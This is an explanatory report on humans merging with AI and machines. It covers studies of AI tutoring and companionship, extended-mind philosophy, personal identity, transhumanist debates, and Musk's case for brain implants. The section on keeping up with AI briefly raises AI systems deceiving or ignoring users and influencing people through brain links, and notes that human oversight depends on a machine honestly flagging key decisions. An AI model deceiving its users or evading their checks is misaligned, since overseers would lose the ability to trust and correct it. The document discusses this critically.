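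Other experiments found that AI improved learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Its designers had given it worked solutions and told it to guide students one step at a time. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort than people who practised alone, but later wrote better letters without AI. Seeing a good AI-written example helped about as much as practising with the tool.

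The results conflict largely because people use the AI in different ways. People tend to learn less when the AI does the part they need to practise, and more when it shows good examples or makes them work through a problem. Bastani's study is the best evidence for this, because it compared two versions of the same chatbot. Losing a skill matters less if the tool is always available and reliable, as calculators are. The Pakistani trial shows the danger when it is not. None of these experiments followed people for several years, so the long-term effects are unknown.

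### Companions and agents

Many young people also turn to AI for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries, in which more than a third had an AI companion. Most of them found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives.

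These figures don't show that AI is replacing friends. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Users in most countries most often rated their AI companionship as medium quality, although almost half in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault quotes the researchers' warning that loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may change their social lives, or something else may explain both. The first possibility could explain the whole pattern without AI making anyone lonelier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them use an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Then 33% of users are lonely, compared with 14% of non-users. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a real effect of AI using a survey taken at one time.

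Experiments provide better evidence, but they have been short. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that a conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as one with another person, at least for a while. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but people chose how long to spend on it, so this result, like the survey's, doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier.

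Personal agents go further, because they act in a person's name. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. On 2 December 2026, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Setting up an account takes little commitment, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how many decisions people leave to an agent.

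### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil gave dates for several steps towards merging people with machines, which makes his forecasts easy to check. The 2009 and 2029 dates come from *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002), and the other two come from his 2008 article in Scientific American.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays directly onto the retina and provide full visual virtual reality | 2009 | Wrong. Companies later sold glasses with small displays, but phones are still the usual screen |
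| Fast wireless internet everywhere, at all times | 2009 | Too early, but close to true in rich countries today |
| Neural implants improve the senses, memory and thinking | 2020s | Implants restore lost abilities in patients but do not enhance healthy people |
| Billions of robots the size of blood cells work inside the brain | 2029 | No one has shown a working version in a person |
| Virtual meetings seem "compellingly real" | 2030 | Headsets are fairly convincing for sight and sound, but much less so for touch |

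Memory implants have made some progress. In 2018, a team that included Theodore Berger, whose chips Kurzweil had mentioned in 2008, reported that electrical stimulation improved memory test scores by about 35%. But the participants were a small group of epilepsy patients who already had brain electrodes for medical reasons.

The forecast about tiny robots relies on miniaturisation. Kurzweil said that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a machine a millimetre wide would reach the size of a red blood cell in about 28 years, close to his date of 2029. But engineers would also have to power and steer billions of these machines, keep them from blocking blood vessels, and show regulators that they were safe, and the rate at which electronics shrink can't be used to predict when they would do any of this.

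### Which kind of joining keeps pace with computing?

Joining people to machines through software spreads almost as fast as companies can supply computing power, because it needs no surgery and most users already own a phone or computer. By Zuckerberg's figures, the number of accounts Muse gained in six weeks is tens of thousands of times the number of people who have brain–computer interfaces after more than two decades of trials.

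Better computing also improves brain implants. In 2017, the fastest brain implant users typed about eight words a minute by moving a cursor. Much of the improvement since then has come from neural networks that decode attempted speech. But computing power is no longer scarce for this work. Card and colleagues trained their decoder in 24 to 36 hours on a single gaming graphics card.

The connection between brains and machines improves much more slowly than AI chips do. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, that number grows about 2.7-fold in a decade, while the price-performance of AI chips, at its recent pace, grows more than 50-fold. Electrode counts in human implants have grown at a rate close to the one for neurons, doubling about every six years from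 96 in the first BrainGate participant in 2004 to 1,024 in Neuralink's first recipient in 2024.

Regulation also affects how much people can use an implant. For the first nine months, the trial's rules required a researcher to be present whenever Card's participant used his implant, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day in a few sessions a week. After regulators let his carers connect the equipment, he averaged 9.5 hours and used it almost every day. Other delays are harder to shorten than this procedural one. Finding out how an electrode behaves after ten years in a human brain takes at least ten years. A patient who wants more electrodes also needs another operation, whereas a company can give all its users a better AI model overnight.

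## Is there a real boundary between a person and their tools?

A brain implant seems much more like part of a person than an AI model in a distant data centre does, mainly because the implant is inside the body. But the skin is only one possible boundary. People could also base the boundary on where a thing came from, who controls it, whether it helps produce conscious experience, or whether damaging it injures someone.

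### Tests that disagree

| Case | Inside the skin? | Did the person's body grow it? | Can the person control it at will? | Does damaging it injure the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donated kidney | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brain stimulator that adjusts itself | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Artificial hand | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Notebook of someone with memory loss | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
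| AI assistant on a phone | No | No | Partly | Rarely |

Only the hand passes every test. A donated kidney grew in someone else's body and its recipient can't control it, yet nobody considers it a tool.

The boundary between people and AI is also hard to draw by origin. *Instrumental succession* describes language models as "built from human thought" and concludes that people and AI are already merging. But library books also consist of human thought, and readers don't merge with the books they borrow.

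The philosopher Keith Butler proposed control as the test of what counts as part of a person's mind, because the brain always has the final say over what the person does. The philosopher Andy Clark replied in *Memento's Revenge* that this test would also exclude much of the brain. If only the frontal lobes make final decisions, a person's stored memories would not count as part of their mind.

If a person includes only the parts needed for consciousness, the boundary excludes even more. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, but people can be conscious without it. Doctors in China found that a 24-year-old woman had never had one.

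The moral test can conflict with ownership. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant in 2010 that warned her of coming seizures. When its maker ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. She later said it had been part of her. US law takes a narrower view of phones. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The Court protected phones as belongings full of private information, although Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might think they were part of human anatomy.

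### Otto's notebook

Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument against a boundary at the skin. Their thesis, called the extended mind, is that tools outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit.

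Suppose a player had a brain implant that turned the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button and the game console do the same work, so Clark and Chalmers argue that they should count too. Under their parity principle, if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

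Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was there before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

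Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. One could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. They think both descriptions add a needless step, since neither Otto nor Inga normally thinks about where the information is.

They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

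- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary, and Clark later used only the first three. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not count as part of his mind. The argument also covers only some mental states. Clark and Chalmers accept that conscious experience may depend entirely on the brain.

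### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" The answer they attribute to Clark is that it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse him of confusing being connected to something with being part of it. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely and reliably connected to the muscle, but it is not part of the muscle.

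Adams and Aizawa say that whether something thinks depends on what happens inside it. They propose that thinking must involve "non-derived" content, meaning content that does not depend on people agreeing what a symbol stands for. The words in Otto's notebook don't qualify, because they mean something only through how English speakers use them. Human memory also follows patterns that notebooks do not. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list best, while a notebook keeps every item equally well.

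Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a single neuron can think by itself, and that their contribution to the whole system is what matters. He also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. We would count that store as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words would have borrowed meanings. As for the different patterns, Clark expects processes inside the brain to differ from one another as much as they differ from the notebook.

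The objection that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of it is the weaker one, because they rely on what the notebook does for Otto, not just on his being connected to it. The stronger objection is that notebooks work differently from memory. Otto's notebook can hold a belief if a belief is whatever guides action in the right way, but not if a belief must also fade, change and combine with other memories as human beliefs do. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so experiments on memory cannot yet settle which view of belief is right.

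In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher defend Clark and Chalmers's main argument against the charge of a fallacy, but they propose another condition. They think a mind extends only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its symbols mean. Otto might meet this condition if he corrected his notebook when it was wrong.

According to a rival view, embedded cognition, people depend heavily on tools, but the tools are not literally parts of the mind. On both views, Otto will get lost without his notebook. The views may differ more on how serious it would be to take the notebook from him. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person.

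### Does an AI assistant count?

An AI assistant on a phone easily meets two of the three conditions that Clark kept. Many people use one constantly and can reach it within seconds, although an outage or an unpaid subscription can cut them off. The third condition, automatic trust, is harder to meet. Clark thought that searching Google on a phone failed it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. A model is "consulted, not extended", because its answers can sound confident and be wrong, so a sensible user checks them.

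Oddly, a careless student who believes everything the assistant produces has a more extended mind than a student who checks it, because only the first meets the condition. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of an "AI extender", proposed by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold in 2019, which does not require automatic trust.

Clark and Chalmers's fourth feature, that the person has already accepted the information, distinguishes two uses of the same assistant. If someone dictates a friend's address and asks for it a month later, the assistant works like Otto's notebook. If they ask about an unfamiliar disease, the assistant composes an answer they have never seen or accepted, so using it is more like asking a doctor. An assistant that stores someone's notes could therefore be part of their memory without its medical knowledge becoming their own.

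Clark has become more open to including AI. Downes (2025) quotes him as expecting people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I.", provided they properly integrate its information with what they already know. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark gives the example of Go, in which people began to play more original moves after AI programs beat the best players. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as habits that make delegated thinking help a person's own abilities rather than weaken them.

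People can check an assistant and still trust it automatically, because they can do much of the checking in advance. Someone who has learned that an assistant is reliable on train times but poor on legal questions can trust its train times and check its legal answers. People treat their own memories in much the same way. But a company can replace the model overnight, and the user may not know that what they learned no longer applies.

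The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related objection to counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He argued that the parts of a brain evolved to cooperate, but other people can tamper with anything in a shared space. Clark answered that people do not check everything they see either, and often miss large changes to a scene in a film. The objection is still stronger against an AI assistant than against a notebook, because nobody else normally writes in Otto's notebook, while the company that owns the assistant may want to sell the user something.

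It may also matter who starts the search for information. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions using passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that this collection was not part of the chatbot's own extended memory, whereas Otto's notebook is part of his. Otto decides when to open his notebook, but a separate app chose Digital Andy's passages and passed them to the language model. By the same reasoning, an agent that acts before its user has thought of anything looks less like an extension of that user than a tool does when the user picks it up.

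Adams and Aizawa's objection about borrowed meaning may be weaker for AI than for pencils. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet important conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. But a system with meanings of its own could be a second mind rather than part of its user's. Clark and Chalmers allow for some overlap between minds, suggesting that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might store some of the customer's beliefs.

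### Have people always been cyborgs?

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 for a person modified to survive in space. Donna Haraway gave it a wider meaning in *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985). She argued that three boundaries had broken down: between humans and animals, between living things and machines, and between the physical and the non-physical. She wrote that everyone was already a cyborg by the late twentieth century.

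Haraway's purpose was mainly political. If "human", "machine" and "woman" have no fixed essence, people can challenge the social roles others have given them. She also knew that cyborgs came partly from military research, so she did not simply welcome the technology. Her argument gives reasons to distrust a single sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that every tool is part of its user.

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark claims that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of how they think, and that people did this with speech and writing long before electronics. He still keeps the living person at the centre of cognition. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound".

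If Clark is right, smartphones and AI have increased people's dependence on tools without creating a new kind of person. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that the change goes further, because working with a language model can be closer to forming an intention than to using any earlier technology. They call the result "midtended" agency, a blend of "intended" and "extended". For example, when software suggests the next sentence of an email and the writer accepts it because it seems to be what they were about to say, it is hard to tell whether the writer intended that sentence or only approved it.

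People have always used tools to think, and secretaries and ghostwriters have long supplied words for other people, so using AI to write is not completely new. But AI can compose as a human collaborator does while being as widely and constantly available as a notebook, which makes it a larger change than a faster calculator.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Someone who uses tools still has a human brain. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil considers the more radical possibility that a person could become a machine. He imagines a scanner that records every detail of his brain and a computer that runs the copy. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and is sure that it is Ray Kurzweil. But Kurzweil could have slept through the scan and never known about it. He would also object if someone then offered to dispose of his old brain because he no longer needed it, so he concludes that the copy is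 not him.

Next he imagines surgeons replacing a few of his neurons with artificial ones that do the same job. His friends notice no difference, and neither does he. The surgeons continue until nothing biological remains in his brain. There is never a second Ray, and he seems to survive every step.

Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the 15th anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that gradually replacing him with artificial parts is equivalent to copying him and destroying the original, because both leave an artificial Kurzweil and no biological one. If copying him and destroying the original would kill him, gradual replacement must kill him too. Yet his body replaces its own matter all the time, which would mean that he is always dying and giving way to someone similar, a puzzle he leaves unsolved.

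Kurzweil exaggerates when he claims that all the particles in his body and brain change within weeks. In 2006, researchers in Sweden used carbon from nuclear weapons tests to date neurons in the human cerebral cortex and found them about as old as the people they came from. These neurons replace many of their molecules but largely keep their DNA, so natural turnover is less complete than the replacement he imagines.

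The two procedures also reach the same result by different routes, and philosophers disagree about whether the route matters.

| Case | Psychological continuity | Bodily continuity | Derek Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy exists and the original lives | The original is you, on most versions | The original is you | The copy has much of what matters to you |
| A copy exists and the original dies | You survive as the copy, on some versions | You die | What matters survives |
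| Artificial neurons gradually replace yours | You survive | Disputed | What matters survives |

On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a person survives if their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. But a computer could run two copies of Kurzweil's mind. Each would continue his psychology equally well, and since they would be two different people, they could not both be him. Defenders usually add that a person survives only if no other continuation is equally good. Whether the first copy is Kurzweil then depends on whether someone switches on the second, which seems irrelevant to the first copy's own life.

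Bodily continuity avoids that problem, because the copy has a different body. But it doesn't make clear whether a person survives the gradual replacement of their body parts. The body changes slowly and never stops working, so it might count as the same body, just as a ship can survive the replacement of its planks. Philosophers who identify people with living organisms could argue that the person dies if artificial parts take over enough of the work that keeps the organism alive, but they would have to say how much is enough.

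In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that people should care about psychological continuity, not whether they remain the same person. He imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought that once we know what happened to the body and that the replica has the traveller's memories and plans, there is no further fact about whether it is "really" the same person. In his view, psychological continuity can matter even when the existence of two copies rules out identity.

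Parfit's answer fits Kurzweil's examples best because it explains why they seem to conflict. We expect a yes-or-no answer in every case, but a person's memories and brain cells can be preserved to different degrees. Parfit's answer may not persuade someone about to enter the machine, who wants to know whether they will wake up.

### Would the replacement be conscious?

These answers usually assume that the artificial brain has experiences. If it had none, it could keep Kurzweil's memories and sense of humour but feel nothing. Parfit's view would then be much less reassuring, because most people want more from survival than a machine that behaves as they did.

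The philosopher John Searle doubted that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. In his 1980 Chinese room example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions perfectly by following written rules, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols does not produce understanding. Critics reply that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the person does not, much as a brain understands English although no single neuron does.

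Searle later considered gradual replacement too, and thought a patient's experience might slowly shrink while the artificial parts kept producing normal behaviour. Chalmers replied in 1995 that, on this account, a patient halfway through would see faded colours but sincerely report bright ones. He found it implausible that a rational person with no apparent fault in their thinking could be so wrong about their own experience. This is a good reason to doubt Searle's story, but does not rule it out.

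In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that consciousness may depend on what a brain is made of as well as how it processes information. She proposes putting a chip into a part of the brain that supports experience and asking the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient reported losing half their vision, that would be strong evidence that the chip does not support experience. A report that nothing was missing would prove less, because a chip that perfectly copied the neurons' signals would produce the same report with or without experience.

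Kurzweil agrees that no objective test can determine whether a machine is conscious. He predicts that people will accept machines' claims to be conscious because the machines will be so convincing, but he calls this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument.

Faster computers would not settle whether a machine can be conscious, because the disagreement does not depend on speed. If the person in Searle's room followed the rules a million times faster, they would still understand no Chinese. And if the right program is enough for consciousness, it should be enough on a slow machine too. A computer simulating a brain at a thousandth of its normal speed would take about 17 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, but it would perform the same steps as a faster one. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of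 a system affect one another, so an ordinary computer would have almost none however fast it ran.

More computing power could bring a detailed brain simulation sooner, if scientists also learned which details to copy. The simulation would probably claim to be conscious, as the original person did, but both Searle and his critics would expect that, so the claim would not settle their disagreement. Evidence from patients is also limited. Cochlear implants replace the work of damaged cells in the ear, and brain implants read or stimulate living tissue. No one has yet received an artificial replacement for a part of the brain that supports experience, so nobody can report what it is like.

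## Should people merge with their machines?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bioconservatism is the view that people should refuse some changes to human nature, even safe and wanted ones. The best-known arguments between the two sides date from the early 2000s and mostly concern genetic engineering, so some do not apply to brain implants or AI.

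### The transhumanist case

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) defends what transhumanists call morphological freedom, each person's right to decide which technologies to apply to their own body. Bostrom thinks a liberal democracy should normally limit that freedom only when someone uses it to harm another person.

Opponents say enhancement would undermine human dignity. Bostrom replies that "dignity" can mean either a right to basic respect or a kind of excellence, and that beings with far greater abilities than ours could have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no reason why an existing group should lose its status when a new one is recognised.

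The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. Bostrom answers that something is not good merely because it is natural, since cancer, dementia and a capacity for genocide are natural too. Kass also feared a future like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that most people in that novel are less capable than we are, because their government deliberately stunted them.

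Others have predicted war between enhanced and ordinary people. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90% of the population could already kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this. The comparison is weak because a small group with sole access to very capable AI might have a common cause and an overwhelming advantage, which tall people lack. Bostrom accepts that extreme cases are different, and thinks anyone creating a being able to take over the planet would first have to ensure that it was humane.

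Kurzweil claims that a merged civilisation "will remain human", even when most of its intelligence is nonbiological. He defines humanity by its drive to extend its physical and mental reach. By that definition, almost nothing people did to themselves could make them inhuman, so they could remain human and still lose qualities that others value, such as kindness. Kurzweil also expects that people who refuse enhancement will be unable to keep up, but that the new intelligences will look after them, using only a trivial part of their power. Using so little of their power would make this easy, but it doesn't explain why they would want to do it.

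### What bioconservatives want to protect

Fukuyama (2004) argues in *Transhumanism* that equality might be the first thing lost. In his view, people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. Transhumanists want to change that essence, and he asks what rights enhanced people would claim compared with those left behind.

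But if the essence matters more than intelligence, a device that only raises intelligence should leave its user's rights unchanged. Fukuyama's worry is stronger as a political prediction, because people with much greater abilities might stop treating others as equals. He also argues that good and bad traits depend on each other. He writes that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, so nobody can foresee all the effects of changing one trait.

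The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing genetic enhancements for their children. Wienmeister (2022) explains in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that Habermas thought people can see themselves as in charge of their own lives, and as one another's equals, because nobody designed them. Children can question how their parents raised them and reject some of it, but they cannot undo a genetic change. Habermas made an exception for treating disease, because the future child would presumably agree to it.

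Bostrom replies that children don't choose the genes they get by chance either. Other critics say Habermas exaggerates how far genes determine a life. Wienmeister answers that Habermas's argument concerns how people understand themselves, however much their genes influence them. Much then depends on how designed children would feel, which nobody knows. In the 1970s, some people wrongly predicted that children conceived through IVF would suffer severe psychological harm. The magazine New Humanist asks whether people might instead feel wronged if their parents had denied them genetic protection against cancer.

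Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, also rejects the argument from autonomy, partly because it doesn't explain what could be wrong with adults enhancing themselves. He objects to the desire for mastery, which he thinks makes people forget that their talents are partly gifts. As people control more, others can blame them for more. Today a basketball coach can blame a player for standing in the wrong place, but might one day blame the player for being too short.

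Sandel also fears that people would become less willing to help one another, and he compares this to insurance. Suppose half the members of a health plan will each cost $2,000 a year and the other half $10,000. If nobody knows who is in which half, everyone pays $6,000. If genetic tests reveal who is, the healthy half leave and the rest pay $10,000. Similarly, successful people have a reason to share with others if they know their talents came from luck, but less reason if they believe they made themselves.

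Sandel approves of medicine and of helping children develop their talents, but he condemns high-pressure parenting, which he thinks genetic enhancement resembles. His argument identifies a motive people should distrust, but it doesn't give them a clear way to decide which devices to refuse.

### Which arguments apply to implants and software?

| Argument | Genetic change before birth | Implant that an adult chooses | AI on a phone |
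|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights depend on a shared nature (Fukuyama) | Applies | Applies if implants make some people far more capable | Applies only to differences in power |
| Changing one trait alters others (Fukuyama) | Applies | Applies, but doctors can often switch the device off | Applies mainly through habits |
| Nobody should design another person (Habermas) | Applies | Mostly does not apply | Mostly does not apply |
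| People should value what they did not choose (Sandel) | Applies | Applies to enhancement but not to treatment | Applies to constant self-improvement |

Deep brain stimulation provides some evidence for Fukuyama's point about linked traits. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose implant let him move but made him manic. With it switched off, he was calm but confined to bed, and in that state he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on. A person can't switch off an inherited gene this way, but the case shows that even a reversible change can force someone to give up one valued part of life for another.

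Habermas's argument could apply to implants if parents chose them for their children. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or similar technology can increase their intelligence. A child's brain would develop around such a device, so removing it later might not undo its effects. The argument is also relevant when a company can change an adult's implant or AI assistant remotely, because the user then shares control with people they may never be able to question.

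Sandel's worry about people who think they made themselves may apply less to AI than to genetic enhancement, because someone who depends on a monthly AI subscription has a regular reminder that their abilities are not all their own work.

### Would merging help people keep up with AI?

Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, gives a more urgent reason to merge. At a conference in Dubai, he said people would need a closer link with machines to stay relevant, and that this was "mostly about bandwidth", according to Fortune (2017). According to Dezeen, he said computers communicate at a trillion bits a second, and people speaking or typing at 10. He suggested a faster link might solve both "the control problem and the usefulness problem". In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" from AI.

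His argument has five steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
2. People who cannot keep up will become useless or lose control of AI.
3. The main obstacle is the slow link between brains and computers.
4. Implants can make that link much faster.
5. People with implants can therefore stay useful and in control.

Recent progress makes the first step plausible. The second is partly right, since people could lose jobs to much faster machines, but controlling something does not always require matching its speed. A director can run a company of thousands with a few instructions a day, and a single bit is enough to tell a machine to stop. The director mainly needs honest information and staff who follow instructions. If an AI system deceives or ignores its users, a faster link won't fix that, and a link that also sends signals into the brain could give the system a new way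 to influence them.

Musk's own figures count against the third step. Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, an unofficial collection of his remarks, quotes him as saying in 2024 that a person averages less than one bit a second over a whole day. Conversation carries about 13 bits a second, so someone who talked for two hours a day and was otherwise silent would average about one. People therefore leave their existing link idle most of the time. They seem to be limited less by the link than by how often they think of something worth communicating.

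The fourth step is uncertain for healthy people, who can already speak at close to Zheng and Meister's estimated limit of 10 bits a second. Implants are also improving slowly.

The fifth step has a deeper problem. Suppose a person can properly judge one decision every ten seconds, while the machine joined to them makes 1,000 a second. If the person has to approve every decision, the pair works at a ten-thousandth of the machine's speed, and a rival that leaves people out will overtake it. This is Amdahl's law with a person as the slow step. If the machine runs at full speed, the person can check only one decision in 10,000, and the machine makes the rest alone. An implant that made the person ten times faster would raise that to one in 1,000, but a machine that got 49% faster each year would cancel this gain in less than six years.

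If the person checked only the most important decisions, as a director does, they would need the machine to pick out those decisions honestly. Getting a machine to do that is much of the control problem that the implant was supposed to solve.

Experiments with ordinary software also suggest that adding a person doesn't always help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. These studies did not involve implants, but they suggest that people can stay useful without surgery as long as they are better than AI at part of the work.

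Kurzweil has the best reply to the objection about speed. He imagines nonbiological intelligence at billions of places inside the brain, rather than "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer. The person would then think with the machine, so its decisions would not have to wait for a slow human's approval. The 10-bit limit describes how people behave today, and might not apply to a brain whose slowest parts had been replaced with artificial ones.

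Merging with machines would avoid the bottleneck of slow human thought only if most of the thinking no longer passed through biological neurons, which Kurzweil considers about ten million times slower than electronics. By the end of the century, he expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. The biological part would then contribute almost nothing. The original person could still be in control only if they had survived the change, and philosophers disagree about whether they would.

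Nobody has built the technology to merge people with machines, and advanced AI could easily arrive first. Some forecasters expect that in 2027 AI will outperform the best human AI researchers. Merging is therefore a poor plan for controlling the AI systems of the next few years, whatever it might achieve later.

### Unequal access and pressure to adopt

Access to implants is already very unequal. By a common estimate, only about one in twenty adults who could benefit from a cochlear implant has one, decades after they became available. Software is much cheaper, but even a $20 monthly subscription would take more than a fifth of the income of someone living on $3 a day. Fukuyama thought biotechnology would probably be out of reach for people in the poorest countries.

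Equal access might not produce equal benefits. In one large study of customer-service workers, an AI assistant made novices about a third more productive and hardly helped the most experienced. In an experiment with small businesses in Kenya, AI advice helped the stronger firms and harmed the weaker ones. AI could therefore narrow or widen the gaps between people, depending on the work.

Enhancement can also become hard to refuse. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for a job worth $100,000 to each of them, and a $4,000 device doubles its owner's chance relative to each rival who lacks it. The first buyer's chance rises from 10% to about 18%, a gain worth about $8,200. If the other nine already have the device, the last applicant's chance is about 5% without it and 10% with it, so the device is still worth about $4,700 to that applicant. Everyone therefore buys one, each applicant's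 chance returns to 10%, and each is $4,000 worse off. The outcome would be better if the device also made people better at the job.

Sandel calls such enhancement "a bid for compliance", because people use it to meet the demands of a competitive society. He mentions sports teams whose members criticised anyone who played without stimulants. Some employers already put similar pressure on staff to use AI. In 2025, the chief executive of Shopify told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, and the head of Coinbase said he had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not started using AI tools.

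A worker can stop using a chatbot after changing jobs, but removing an implant means another operation. Laws against requiring implants would help, but workers would still feel pressure to get them if employers preferred applicants who had them.

### When the maker stops supporting a device

The American company Second Sight sold Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. It stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the next year. More than 350 people had received one, and they could no longer rely on the company for repairs or replacement parts. A magazine investigation in 2022 described a user whose implant suddenly stopped working in a New York subway station.

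Autonomic Technologies, which made an implant for severe headaches, closed in 2019, leaving more than 700 people without support. One of them, an electrical engineer, has kept his implant working by repairing the external equipment himself. Rita Leggett had to give up her epilepsy implant when its maker ran out of money.

Support for an implant can continue after its maker fails. The French company that first developed the retinal implant with 378 pixels became insolvent, and an American company bought the technology in 2024 and continued the work. But patients cannot count on a buyer appearing. Regulators could require makers to set aside money for repairs and removal before selling an implant, and to release the technical details if they close. These requirements would raise the price of implants and be hardest for small companies to afford.

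People can lose software too. When OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Losing the model required no surgery, but companies can withdraw software from millions of people at once.

### What brain data can reveal

Reading thoughts is harder than recording brain signals. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. They first had to train the method on each person for about 16 hours in the scanner. It worked poorly on other people, and participants could defeat it by thinking about something else.

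Consumer headsets record much cruder signals, but their makers often keep the data. In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain, examined the policies of 30 companies that sold such devices. It found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data and set no meaningful limits on that access. Signals that reveal little today could reveal more later, because companies can reanalyse stored recordings with better software.

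### The law in late 2026

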